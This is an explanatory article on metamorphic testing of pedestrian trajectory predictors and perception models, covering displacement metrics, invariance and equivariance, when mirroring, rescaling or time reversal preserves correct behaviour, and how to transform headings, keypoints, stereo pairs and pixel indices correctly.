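# Mirroring and rescaling scenes to test motion and perception models

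## What the models do and why they are hard to test

Mirroring and rescaling tests check computer models that interpret a scene or forecast how people and vehicles will move through it. A tester runs the model on a scene, swaps the scene's left and right or changes its scale, and runs the model again. If the change should not matter, the second output should equal the first after the same reflection or rescaling. The method is attractive mainly because the tester does not need the correct answer for either run, and for many of these models a correct answer is hard to obtain or does not exist.

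Motion and perception models run in self-driving cars and mobile robots. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes the traditional design of driving software as a chain of perception, prediction and planning. Many newer systems instead use a single network to go from sensor data to driving actions. Mirroring and rescaling tests mostly concern perception and prediction.

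A perception model takes an image or a laser scan and returns a description of what is in it. The description may be a class ("dog"), a bounding box (the rectangle that encloses the dog), or a set of keypoints (the coordinates of body parts such as elbows and knees).

A trajectory predictor takes the recent positions of a person or vehicle, usually with a map of the surroundings, and returns positions for the next few seconds. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (Spieker, Belmecheri and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as learning a probability distribution P(Y | X, M), where X is the past positions, M is the map and Y is the future positions. In practice, the model represents this distribution with a finite set of possible paths. For cars and other road users, *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) gives the usual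 number as six, each with a confidence score, and describes the map as a graph of lanes and crosswalks. Research on pedestrians often uses 20 paths, and the map may be an overhead picture in which each colour marks a kind of surface. Pedestrian models commonly take 8 positions over 3.2 seconds and predict the next 12 over 4.8 seconds.

### One recording, many possible futures

Trajectory predictors are hard to test because a recording shows only one of the ways a person might have moved next. The obvious test is to compare the model's output with what the person did, which datasets make easy because every recording includes it. But a pedestrian who goes left at a fork in a path might just as well have gone right, and a model that predicted "right" made no avoidable mistake. *Social GAN* (Gupta, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) states that a partial history has no single correct continuation.

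In *The Garden of Forking Paths*, Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2019) tried to supply the alternative futures that recordings of real scenes lack. They rebuilt seven real scenes in a driving simulator, showed human annotators the first five seconds of each situation, and had them steer one pedestrian to a set destination without hitting anything. This produced 750 paths for 127 pedestrians, an average of 5.9 different futures each. The paths show that the same past has several natural continuations, but the dataset can't be used to estimate how often real pedestrians would choose each one, because the researchers set the destinations.

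Builders of driving datasets have also started using several reference paths per scene. Xu and colleagues had expert raters score three possible five-second paths for the car at critical moments, from 0 to 10. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduced a "multi-maneuver score", which compares a planned path with several reference paths, such as the expert's own or the same turn at the wrong speed. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) adopted this score with at least three references per scene. These methods are fairer, but somebody has to produce the extra references and ratings for every new scene.

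### Displacement errors and best-of-N

Most published results are still based on two distances between the predicted path and the single recorded path. The recorded future positions are p₁, …, p_T, and the predicted ones are q₁, …, q_T.

- The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the two paths over all time steps: ADE = (1/T) · (|q₁ − p₁| + … + |q_T − p_T|).
- The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step alone: FDE = |q_T − p_T|.

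Suppose a walker stands at (0, 0), with positions in metres and one step per second. In the recording, the walker goes straight on through (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). Suppose also that a model returns three paths.

| Predicted path | Positions | Distances from the recording | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, nearly straight | (1, 0.1), (2, 0.2), (3, 0.3) | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B, left turn | (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2) | 0, 1.41, 2.83 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
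| C, back the way the walker came | (−1, 0), (−2, 0), (−3, 0) | 2, 4, 6 | 4.00 | 6.00 |

Now suppose the walker had instead turned left, exactly along path B. A's ADE would rise from 0.20 to 1.34 and B's would fall to zero, even though the model's forecast would be the same and therefore no better or worse.

The usual remedy is best-of-N scoring. The model produces N paths, and the evaluator reports only the smallest ADE and the smallest FDE among them (also written minADE and minFDE). In the example, the best-of-3 scores are 0.20 and 0.30, whereas the averages over all three paths are 1.87 and 3.04. This scoring no longer penalizes a model for also offering the left turn, but it doesn't penalize path C either, even if C leads through a wall.

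Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) showed how forgiving best-of-20 scoring is in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*. They tested one of the simplest possible predictors, a constant velocity model that repeats the walker's last step in a straight line. Its average ADE on five standard scenes was 0.39 metres. They then drew 20 straight lines per walker, each turned by a random angle with a standard deviation of 25 degrees, and kept the best one. The average fell to 0.28 metres, against 0.32 for Gupta and colleagues' neural network, Social GAN, under the same rule, though the network did better in three of the five scenes. The random angles contain no information about the walker, so the improvement came only from having 20 attempts.

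In their review *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction*, Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues (2025) conclude that best-of-N scores become more biased as N grows, because a model can reach a deceptively low error just by producing many samples. They add that the leading models often differ by only a few centimetres. Other scores have different weaknesses. Knoche and colleagues compare minFDE with the miss rate, the share of people and vehicles for which no predicted endpoint lands near the recorded one (within 2 metres, on one popular benchmark). A model can improve its minFDE by bunching all six paths around the most likely destination, but spreading them out helps the miss rate, so a model tuned for one score tends to do worse on the other.

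### The oracle problem and metamorphic testing

Software testers faced this difficulty long before neural networks were trained on pedestrian data. They call a procedure that can decide whether a program's output is correct an oracle. The oracle problem arises when no such procedure exists or when it is impractical to run. In the classic reference, *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, Weyuker (1982) argued that testers often have no oracle in practice.

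Trajectory predictors are harder to test than perception models. A photo of a dog has a correct bounding box, although paying people to draw boxes on a million photos is expensive. A pedestrian at a fork could take either path, so there is no single correct path to check a prediction against.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test programs whose outputs are hard to check. They observed that testers usually discard a test once the program has passed it, although its input and output could help to build the next test. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route of length 34 from c to a is the shortest, but it is easy to run the program again from a to c. If every link works in both directions and the two lengths differ, the program has a bug. A second check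 uses a point b on the route. The shortest distances from c to b and from b to a must add up to 34. In the example, a line of code omits a comparison between the old distance and the new one, and the extra runs together expose this bug without anyone having to work out the true shortest route.

The original input is the source case, and the input made from it is the follow-up case. The rule that connects their outputs is a metamorphic relation. Spieker and colleagues give a formal definition. For a program P and any two inputs x and y,

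r_in(x, y) ⇒ r_out(P(x), P(y)).

Whenever the inputs x and y stand in the relation r_in, the outputs P(x) and P(y) must stand in the relation r_out. For the route program, r_in holds when y is the same journey as x in reverse, and r_out holds when the two lengths are equal. For a mirroring test of a trajectory predictor, r_in holds when y is the scene x reflected, map included, and r_out holds when the paths in P(y) are the reflections of those in P(x). A violation is a pair of outputs that breaks r_out by more than a tolerance. The tolerance is hard to set when the model draws its paths at random, so Spieker and colleagues had to devise a statistical rule for it in 2024, when they ran what they believed were the first metamorphic tests of human trajectory prediction.

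A metamorphic relation is a necessary condition for correctness. If r_in holds and r_out fails, at least one of the two outputs is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. The condition is not sufficient, because a model can pass the test and still predict badly. The constant velocity model and a model that predicts everyone will stand still both pass every mirroring test, since reflecting their input reflects their output exactly. Yet if the walker in the table above had arrived at a steady one metre per second, the constant velocity model would score an ADE of 0 and the stand-still model an ADE of 2 metres.

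A violation is evidence of a bug only if the relation should hold for that input. Chen and colleagues note that their backwards test does not apply to a network with one-way links, where the return trip may in fact be longer. A central theme of Duque Torres's *Classifying, Constraining and Ranking Metamorphic Relations* (2025) is that a relation may hold for some inputs and not for others, so a tester who applies it everywhere will raise false alarms. She therefore treats a violation on a valid input as a sign that a fault is very probable. Whether the relation holds for mirrored streets and mirrored people depends on facts about the world, which testing the model cannot establish.

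### Invariance and equivariance

"The output should match" can mean that the output stays the same or that it changes along with the input. We write f for the model, x for the input and g for the transformation, so gx is the transformed input.

- Invariance: f(gx) = f(x). The output stays the same.
- Equivariance: f(gx) = g f(x). The output undergoes the same transformation as the input.

In a photo 640 pixels wide, a dog's bounding box runs from 100 to 260 pixels, measured from the left edge. If the photo is mirrored, the class should stay the same (invariance), but the box should move with the dog (equivariance). A point at distance u from the left edge moves to 640 − u, so the correct box now runs from 380 to 540, and the old right edge becomes the new left edge. A detector that returned "dog" with a box from 100 to 260 would get the class right, but its box would miss the dog. A tester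 therefore has to decide which property each part of the output should have before writing the comparison.

Trajectory predictors return coordinates, so they should be equivariant, meaning that transforming the input should transform the predicted paths in the same way. Spieker, Lazaar and colleagues (2025) test this in *Metamorphic Testing of Multimodal Human Trajectory Prediction* by mirroring, rotating and rescaling the past trajectory and the map together. For a model with random output, the condition applies to the distribution of paths, since two runs on the same input will differ slightly.

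Testers call such changes label-preserving transformations. The name is slightly misleading, because a label made of coordinates does change. The term means that applying the same change to the old correct answer gives the correct answer for the changed scene. For example, mirroring the dog's box gives the correct box for the mirrored photo.

### Four operations on points

Positions, map outlines and box corners are all points (x, y), and four operations on points cover most of the transformations that testers use.

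| Operation | The point (x, y) goes to | Distances |
|---|---|---|
| Translation by (a, b) | (x + a, y + b) | unchanged |
| Rotation by angle θ about the origin | (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ) | unchanged |
| Reflection about the vertical line x = c | (2c − x, y) | unchanged |
| Scaling by a factor s > 0 about the origin | (sx, sy) | multiplied by s |

The rule for the dog's box is the reflection formula with c = 320, the middle of the photo. Reflection about the horizontal line y = c sends (x, y) to (x, 2c − y). To rotate or scale about a point other than the origin, the tester shifts that point to the origin, applies the formula, and shifts back.

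The last column matters for scoring because ADE and FDE are calculated from distances. Neither score changes if a tester translates, rotates or reflects both the predicted and the recorded path. Scaling both paths by a factor s multiplies both scores by s. Doubling every coordinate in the walker example raises path A's ADE from 0.20 to 0.40, even though the quality of the forecast is the same. Scaling also leaves the timing unchanged, so after doubling, a walker who covered one metre per second covers two units per second. What the test means depends heavily on whether those units still stand for metres.

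Reflection changes a left turn into a right turn, which no combination of rotation, translation and scaling can do. Path B in the table is a left turn, from (0, 0) through (1, 0) and (1, 1) to (1, 2). Rotating it by 90 degrees gives a path through (0, 1) and (−1, 1) to (−2, 1), which is still a left turn for the person walking it. Translation and scaling also keep it a left turn. Reflecting it about the horizontal line y = 0 gives a path through (1, 0) and (1, −1) to (1, −2), which is a right turn.

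## When a transformed scene should produce the same behaviour

Doubling every coordinate in a recording of a town square can represent either a change of units or a larger square. If the tester is switching from metres to half-metres, the square and people's movements stay the same, so the coordinates of the correct predictions must double. If the tester wants a square twice as wide, there is no recording of people crossing it. The correct coordinates then double only if people in larger squares take proportionally longer and faster paths, which they may not.

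### Describing a scene differently and making a different scene

*Towards fully covariant machine learning* (Villar, Hogg and colleagues, 2023) brought the distinction between passive and active symmetries from physics into machine learning. A passive symmetry comes from a choice about how to record the data, such as the origin, axis directions or units, so it holds exactly by definition. An active symmetry is a regularity that persists when somebody physically moves or alters the objects, and an experiment could refute it. Physicists also call passive transformations "alias" (the same thing under another name) and active ones "alibi" (the thing is somewhere else).

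One of their examples is a dropped weight. From a height h, it lands after T = √(2h/a) seconds, where a is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A drop of 5 metres takes 1.01 seconds. In half-metres, h becomes 10 and a becomes 19.6, so T is still 1.01 seconds. Changing the unit of length rescales every quantity that involves length, including acceleration. Dropping the weight from 10 metres doubles h but leaves a unchanged, so the fall takes 1.43 seconds.

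A trajectory predictor receives only coordinates, so its input is the same whether the axes were flipped or the street itself is a mirror image. Suppose walkers on a street keep to the right, and their positions are recorded with x pointing east and y pointing north. If x points west instead, every coordinate is mirrored, and so are the correct paths, because the walkers' behaviour hasn't changed. But the same mirrored coordinates, read with x pointing east, describe a different street. If people there also keep to the right, their paths are not the mirrored ones, so no predictor can be right in both cases.

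Whether a transformed scene is a different scene or a new description of the same one depends on the coordinate convention behind the data. Villar and colleagues observe that in most problems the training and test data share a coordinate system fixed in advance. Any rotation or reflection symmetry in such data is therefore an active one, so a mirroring test of a pedestrian predictor normally tests it on a different street, whatever the tester intended. The rescaling relation of Spieker and colleagues only changes how many pixels the map has, so it is a new description of the same place.

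### The argument behind the test

Every test of this kind relies on an argument with three premises, which testers rarely write out.

1. Symmetry: people in the changed scene do the changed version of what they would have done in the original.
2. Completeness: the tester changed everything that their behaviour depends on.
3. Scope: the changed scene is one that the model's makers intend it to handle.

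The model's output should therefore change to match the scene. Let s be the original scene, g the transformation, x the file that describes s, F(s) what people do in s, and f(x) the model's output. Completeness means that gx accurately describes the changed scene gs. Scope means that f(gx) should be close to F(gs). Symmetry means that F(gs) = gF(s). Since f(x) should be close to F(s), f(gx) should be close to g f(x), which is the equivariance condition.

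When an output has one right answer, the argument also gives a lower bound on the error. Suppose a detector never places the edge of a box more than ε pixels from the truth. Mirroring preserves distances, so after the tester mirrors one of the two outputs, the edges can differ by at most 2ε pixels. If they are 10 pixels apart, at least one is wrong by 5 pixels or more. However, if a premise of the argument is false, a detector with no error can produce the same gap.

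*Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) covers robots that take in images and instructions and return movements. It divides the relations for testing them into two patterns. Adding an irrelevant object away from the planned path should leave the robot's trajectory roughly unchanged, while moving the target object should change it predictably.

#### When behaviour is not symmetric

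*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated robot arm that must push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. If a tester mirrors every object on the table, the red cube must still go to the left, so the correct action is not the mirror image of the original one. The same may be true of pedestrians if they favour one side when they pass each other. *Symmetry Breaking in Pedestrian Dynamics* (2016) describes a model in which walkers' expectations of one another can lead a crowd to develop such a preference without any outside influence.

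Changes of size can fail in the same way. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems* (2025) includes a relation under which a self-driving car avoiding an obstacle should steer the same way when the tester scales the car up or down. That seems doubtful for large changes, since a much wider car has to swing further out to clear the same obstacle. Under a second relation, steering should stay the same when the car's speed changes by some factor, which is open to a similar objection.

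#### When the tester leaves something out

Suppose walkers on an east–west street in Europe use the southern pavement on a hot day because the buildings shade it. Mirroring the map north to south moves them to the northern pavement, but the sun stays in the south. The tester could not transform the sun because the file does not include it. Villar and colleagues give the directions of the sun and gravity as examples of vectors that nobody can actively rotate. If a tester could rotate everything, including hidden influences, turning the scene would be mathematically the same as turning the axes.

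If a scene behaves differently after a rotation, the model's inputs may be missing something that should have rotated too. The same researchers trained models to predict the motion of a double pendulum connected by springs. They built the models so that rotating or reflecting the inputs in three dimensions would rotate or reflect the predictions in the same way. The real pendulum does not behave the same after every rotation, because gravity points down. The researchers left gravity out of the inputs but gave the model one unknown vector to learn. The learned vector was within 0.00016 radians of the true direction of gravity. They also suggest checking for missing vectors by experiment. For example, one could rotate protein molecules and let them fold again. If they fold differently, at least one further vector should have been rotated too.

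Sensor data are easier to mirror correctly because the list of inputs is known. *Cross-Vehicle Transferability of Lateral Velocity Estimation on Production Vehicles* (2026) mirrors recordings for networks that estimate how fast a car is sliding sideways. It reverses the signs of the sideways acceleration, the turning rate, the steering angle and the target value, swaps the left and right wheel speeds, and leaves the forward acceleration and the torques unchanged. Without the swap, a mirrored right turn would become a left turn in which the left wheels covered the longer, outer path.

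They justify the symmetry by the shape of the car, whose left and right halves mirror each other. In the data from one car, 56% of the cornering data came from right turns, but this does not undermine the relation, which only concerns how the car responds to steering. A car can respond to left and right steering in mirrored ways even if its driver turns right more often.

#### When the changed scene is out of bounds

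*Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025) examines metamorphic relations that ChatGPT proposed. One is that scaling an image should give consistent object detection. That is reasonable for modest changes, but no detector can be expected to find a distant pedestrian in a street photo shrunk until that person covers two pixels. Another is that rotating the camera should change the orientation of detected objects without any going missing, although a camera that turns far enough will lose some of them from view.

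Trajectories are harder to alter safely than pictures. According to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), motion data usually have to satisfy constraints from physics, map layout and interactions between road users. An altered scene that breaks one of these constraints may be impossible. For systems in which several cars pool their sensor data, *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) describes a method that inserts and deletes objects in laser scans and filters out invalid scenes.

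### Six transformations and the three premises

The translations, rotations and mirrorings in the table change the scene itself. If the tester only moves the origin or turns the axes, symmetry holds automatically.

| Transformation | Symmetry: does behaviour follow? | Completeness: what else has to change | Scope: how it can go out of bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Yes, if the surroundings move too | Map, other people, vehicles | The scene runs off the edge of the map |
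| Rotation | Yes on level ground | The same, plus slopes and the sun | A street photo ends up on its side |
| Mirroring | Only if people treat left and right alike | The same, plus traffic rules and lettering | The model serves only one driving side |
| Resolution rescaling | Yes, because the scene is the same | Pixel positions of the path and the map together | People shrink to a few pixels |
| Metric rescaling | Usually not, since bodies and walking speeds do not grow with the square | Everything with a length, including things the tester cannot resize | The square is larger than any real one |
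| Time reversal | Roughly, and only for some movements | Order of positions, lane directions, turn labels | People in a video walk backwards |

### Playing a scene backwards

Time reversal swaps a trajectory's past and future positions. Sun, Zhao and He (2020), in *Reciprocal Learning Networks for Human Trajectory Prediction*, assume that pedestrian paths can be reversed because backward paths follow the same social norms and physical constraints as forward ones. They trained one network to predict the future from the past and another to predict the past from the future. They then trained the two together, penalising the forward network whenever the backward network could not recover the original past from the predicted future.

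In *Improving Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving with the Cycle Consistency Loss*, Chakraborty, Bhagat and Cui (2022) applied a similar idea to vehicles, using one network for both directions. A reversed car would drive against traffic on an unchanged map, so they also reversed every lane's direction and swapped the left-turn and right-turn labels. Their data came from Miami and Pittsburgh.

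One variant trained the network on real futures played backwards, which amounts to adding reversed recordings to the training data. The average final displacement error of its best path out of six fell from 1.163 to 1.133 metres. Mixing real and predicted futures brought it down to 1.104, while using only predicted ones raised it to 1.184. The researchers believe that reversal helps by balancing the data, because it changes left turns into right turns and speeding up into slowing down.

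A gain of 3 centimetres suggests that reversed traffic resembles real traffic closely enough to train models on. Testing requires a closer match, because every mismatch is taken as a sign of error, and the assumption of symmetry fails in several ways.

- In right-hand traffic, a northbound car uses the eastern side of the road. Played backwards, it drives south on the eastern side, which is now its left. Reversing the lanes makes the map agree with the car, but the result is a city with left-hand traffic. Likewise, two pedestrians who pass each other on the right pass on the left in reverse.
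- An emergency stop becomes an equally violent start, which most cars could not manage.
- A pedestrian walks up to the kerb, sees a van, and waits while it passes. Backwards, the pedestrian waits for the van to pass and then walks away from the road without crossing.

Physicists would expect problems when a crowd scene is played backwards. *What exactly is 'active matter'?* (te Vrugt, Liebchen and Cates, 2025) describes crowds of people as clearly active, a term that usually refers to things that use energy to move themselves or their surroundings. Under one definition it reviews, active systems break time-reversal symmetry. This is obvious in a reversed video, where everyone walks backwards, but not in a reversed list of positions, which doesn't show which way people are facing.

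Reversal is easier to justify when the relation is geometric. *MetaSpace* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that control robots and drones by showing them two views from a route and asking how they moved from one to the other. If the agent answers "forward" for one order of the views, it should answer "backward" for the other, with the same distance. This relation holds whether or not anyone would really make the return trip.

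Reversal also works when the goal changes along with the order. *RESTA* (2026), a method for training robots from demonstrations, reverses a demonstration of one task to make an example of the paired, opposite task, as opening a drawer is the opposite of closing it. It replaces the old command at each step with one that aims at the next position in the reversed order. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) uses a trained model to reconstruct where vehicles were over the previous five seconds. Reversal is legitimate here because the goal is to work out where a car came from, even if reversed traffic would look nothing like ordinary driving.

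### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, introduced names for the cases in which an assumed symmetry holds, fails or leads to inputs that never occur, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues later defined them for each input separately. Let p(x) be how common an input is, and write F(x) for the correct answer. For an input x that does occur, so that p(x) > 0, and a transformation g:

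- Correct equivariance: gx also occurs, and F(gx) = gF(x).
- Incorrect equivariance: gx also occurs, but F(gx) ≠ gF(x).
- Extrinsic equivariance: gx never occurs, so p(gx) = 0.

Their example is a program that reads digits. The transformation is a half-turn, and the assumption is that the label stays the same. The assumption is correct for a 0, which is still a 0 upside down. It is incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9 and so breaks the symmetry premise. A tester who applied the half-turn to every digit would therefore fault a program for correctly reading the turned 6 as a 9. A 4 becomes a shape that is not a digit, so there is no right answer to compare the program's output with. This case is extrinsic and breaks the scope premise.

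#### The price of a wrong symmetry

What happens to a model that passes the test everywhere, including where the relation is wrong? Wang, Zhu and colleagues derive a minimum for its error. Call the set of inputs that the transformations can turn into one another an orbit. A classifier that satisfies f(gx) = f(x) everywhere has to give a whole orbit a single label. Whichever label y it chooses, it is wrong about every member whose correct label differs from y. Its best choice is the label with the most probability behind it, which leaves an error of

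k(orbit) = min over y of the sum of p(z), taken over all z in the orbit with F(z) ≠ y.

They call this quantity the total dissent. Every input belongs to exactly one orbit, so adding up the orbits gives

error(f) ≥ sum of k(orbit) over all orbits.

The bound is tight, since a model that picks the best label in each orbit reaches it. For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums.

The worked example has four inputs, x₀ to x₃, and one transformation, which swaps x₀ with x₁ and x₂ with x₃. The inputs therefore form two orbits, {x₀, x₁} and {x₂, x₃}.

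| Orbit | Probabilities | Correct labels | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀, x₁ | 0.3 and 0.4 | different | 0.3 |
| x₂, x₃ | 0.3 together | the same | 0 |

If the model gives both x₀ and x₁ the label of x₀, it is wrong about x₁ and the error is 0.4. If it gives both the label of x₁, it is wrong about x₀ and the error is 0.3. The other orbit adds no error, so the error is at least 0.3 regardless of the model's size or the amount of training data.

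In the same example, a perfect classifier gives x₀ and x₁ different labels, so it violates the relation and fails the test whenever the source case is either of them, which is 70% of the time. A model that passes every test, by contrast, is wrong on at least 30% of inputs.

For models that return coordinates, the bound depends on how much the correct answers still vary after the tester undoes the transformation. Suppose that walkers meeting in a corridor always step 0.3 metres to their right, that they do the same in the mirrored corridor, and that both corridors are equally common. A mirror-equivariant model that predicts a step of b metres to the right in one corridor must predict b metres to the left in the other. Its mean squared error is

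½[(b − 0.3)² + (−b − 0.3)²] = b² + 0.09,

which is smallest at b = 0. The best such a model can do is predict that the two walkers will head straight at each other.

If a network's output doesn't change when an image is reflected or given a quarter-turn, it can't distinguish printed 6s from 9s that turn into each other exactly. If the two digits are equally common, it can get at most half of them right, which caps its overall accuracy on printed digits at 90%. Wang, Zhu and colleagues measured 92.5% for such a network and 96.6% for an ordinary one. On the 6s alone, the two networks scored 63% and 95%. They suspect that the first network exceeded 90% because in some fonts an upside-down 9 is slightly different from a 6.

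Extrinsic cases are less predictable. Wang, Park and colleagues trained networks to compare two pictures of three toy ducks and identify which of eight angles the ducks had turned through. When the camera looked down at a slant, rotating the picture was no longer the same as rotating the ducks, and it produced pictures that no camera in the experiment would take. Networks that treated the two rotations as the same still learned better than ordinary ones, especially from little data. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found the opposite when they marked the left and right sides of the robot's table with different shades of grey, so that a mirrored table never occurred. The mirror-equivariant network sorted correctly in 71.5% of trials, and the ordinary one in 99.5%. A model's violation of a symmetry on inputs that never occur is therefore poor evidence of how well it will perform in use.

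### How researchers check their relations

Most relations depend on the judgement of the people who wrote them. Spieker and colleagues chose mirroring and rescaling because they are intuitive and label-preserving, and note that a tester can recover the source case from the follow-up case. A reversible transformation loses no information, but reversibility doesn't show that people would behave the same way in the transformed scene.

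For driving, testers can use traffic rules to decide how a car should respond to a changed scene. In *AUTOMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used large language models to turn 38 traffic rules from Germany and 72 from California into metamorphic relations. Each relation specifies a setting, a change and an expected response. For example, if a car is approaching an intersection and the tester adds a red light, the car should slow down. Three experts in metamorphic testing rated whether each relation matched its rule.

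| Does the relation match its rule? | German rules | Californian rules |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 74.4% | 91.1% |
| Agree | 18.9% | 3.3% |
| Neutral | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| Disagree | 0% | 1.1% |
| Strongly disagree | 5.6% | 0% |

The researchers measured agreement among the experts using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. It was 0.941 for California but only 0.421 for Germany. They suggest that unfamiliar signs, such as the St Andrew's cross at railway crossings, and ambiguous translations may explain the gap.

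The objections show that a relation can be right for some source cases and wrong for others. One relation had the car slow down whenever the tester added a 50 km/h sign, but an expert pointed out that a car already below 50 has no reason to. Another had the car keep its current speed when a green light appeared, which would leave a stationary car standing at the light. AutoMT handles this by selecting source cases that fit each relation, so it applies the speed-limit relation only to cars above the limit.

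The experts only compared relations with rules. To find out whether a violation means bad driving, Liang, Tan and colleagues had 15 licensed drivers watch 118 pairs of original and altered videos and judge whether the driving model's response was reasonable. The drivers' judgements matched the relations' results in 66.2% of cases. In 29.3% of all cases, the relation flagged a violation and the drivers agreed there was a problem. In another 14.8%, it flagged a violation but the drivers considered the response reasonable, so about a third of the flagged violations looked like false alarms. In one of these, the tester had added snow and the model kept its speed, which the drivers thought safe enough. The drivers did not agree closely with one another either (kappa = 0.25).

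Xu, Xiao and colleagues were stricter and accepted only relations that follow from logic or physical law, such as the one about forward and backward movement. They also gave the test to people, who completed 96% of the test cases without a violation, while the AI agents' averages ranged from 44% to 52%. People would have violated the relations more often if many of them were wrong.

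## How to mirror a test case without corrupting it

Mirroring a list of positions takes one line of code, but most test cases also contain angles, labels, text or several linked images, and each needs its own rule. If a tester mirrors the cars' positions but not their headings, the follow-up case describes a street that could not exist. The completeness premise then fails, and the tester's mistake may be the cause of a violation.

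### Scenes seen from above

Reflecting a scene about the line x = 0 changes x to −x and leaves y the same. A vehicle with heading θ, measured anticlockwise from the x-axis, points in the direction (cos θ, sin θ). The reflection turns this into (−cos θ, sin θ), so the heading becomes π − θ. After a reflection about y = 0, the heading becomes −θ instead.

A car driving at 10 metres per second with a heading of 30 degrees has a velocity of (8.7, 5.0). In the mirrored scene, its velocity is (−8.7, 5.0) and its heading is 150 degrees. If the tester leaves the heading at 30 degrees, the car's bonnet points 120 degrees away from its direction of travel, as if the car were skidding backwards. A predictor that uses both inputs could then return almost anything.

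| Quantity | After the reflection x → −x |
|---|---|
| Position (x, y) | (−x, y) |
| Velocity and acceleration in x and y | x component changes sign |
| Heading θ | π − θ |
| Turn rate and steering angle | change sign |
| Speed, forward acceleration, vehicle size, timing | unchanged |
| Lane centre line | points reflected, order unchanged |
| Left and right neighbours and edges of a lane | swapped |
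| "Left turn" and "right turn" labels, indicator lights | swapped |

The turn rate changes sign because it measures how fast the heading θ increases, and the mirrored heading, π − θ, decreases whenever θ increases. The points of a lane keep their order, unlike in time reversal, because cars still drive along the lane from the same end.

Reflecting a scene about a horizontal line is the same as reflecting it about a vertical line and then rotating it 180 degrees. Spieker and colleagues tested both reflections. Testing both adds information over testing one only if the model treats upside-down scenes differently.

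Their predictor starts from an overhead photo, which a first processing step divides into areas such as road and pavement. They mirrored the resulting map instead of the photo. One photo shows the word "Slow" painted on a street, which mirroring would make unreadable, whereas the map has only six classes of surface and no lettering. They also wanted to avoid the unrealistic artefacts that automatic photo editing can introduce. Mirrored photos can carry subtler statistical traces of the flip, too. Because mirroring the map skips the first processing step, the test cannot reveal whether the program would mistake a mirrored pavement for a road.

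### Images and their labels

For a photo, the tester has to sort the model's outputs by what mirroring does to the right answer.

| What mirroring does to the answer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "dog", the number of people, a traffic light's colour, a walker's speed |
| Transforms it | boxes, body keypoints, optical flow, "left of", "turn left" signs |
| Makes it meaningless | the text on a shop front, the class of a sign that has no mirror-image counterpart |

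Mirroring turns a "turn left" sign into a "turn right" sign, so the tester swaps the two classes. A mirrored speed-limit sign has backward digits and no defined meaning, so it is safest to drop such signs from the comparison.

Mirroring turns a box's left edge into its right edge and vice versa, so the tester has to swap the two x-coordinates after reflecting them. Otherwise, the box will have a negative width.

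Body keypoints have names as well as positions. Suppose a woman faces the camera and raises her left hand. In the mirrored photo, the raised hand looks like a right hand, and a model given only this photo should label it as one. The tester therefore reflects the coordinates and swaps "left" and "right" in the names of the shoulders, elbows, hands and other paired parts. Without the swap, the expected left shoulder lies where the mirrored woman's right shoulder is, and even a perfect model is marked wrong on each shoulder by the width of her shoulders.

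Optical flow describes how far each pixel's content moves between two video frames, as a horizontal shift u and a vertical shift v. Mirroring the frames left to right moves each flow vector to its mirrored position and reverses its horizontal component, so (u, v) becomes (−u, v). In a depth map, each value moves with its pixel but does not change.

A stereo pair consists of two photos from cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object appears further to the right in the left camera's photo, and the size of this shift (the disparity) shows how far away the object is. Suppose a post is 400 pixels from the left edge of the left photo and 380 from the left edge of the right photo, a disparity of 20. If both photos are 640 pixels wide, mirroring them puts the post at 240 and 260. The disparity is now −20, which no real object can produce. The tester must also swap the photos, so the mirrored right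 photo becomes the left one. This restores the disparity to 260 − 240 = 20. If the model returns depth for the left photo, its new output is for the right camera's view, so the tester has to compare it with the original depth for that view.

### Counting pixels

When a photo 640 pixels wide is mirrored, a box edge at distance u moves to 640 − u, since edges can lie anywhere from 0 to 640. Pixels are numbered from 0 to 639, so pixel x moves to 639 − x. For example, pixel 100 moves to pixel 539. Subtracting from 640 would give 540 instead, and would send pixel 0 to pixel 640, which doesn't exist. The two rules are consistent because pixel 100 covers the strip from 100 to 101, and mirroring that strip gives 539 to 540, which is pixel 539.

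This mistake can be caught by colouring one pixel, mirroring the picture, and looking for the colour where the formula puts it. Mirroring everything twice and comparing the result with the original doesn't catch it, because 640 − (640 − 100) is 100. That comparison also misses a failure to swap the names of keypoints.

A one-pixel error matters more on a reduced map, which trajectory predictors often use. YNet, the predictor that Spieker and colleagues tested, shrinks the overhead picture to a quarter of its width by default. If the tester mirrors the small map correctly but misplaces the walker by one pixel, the walker ends up four pixels from the right place in the original picture.

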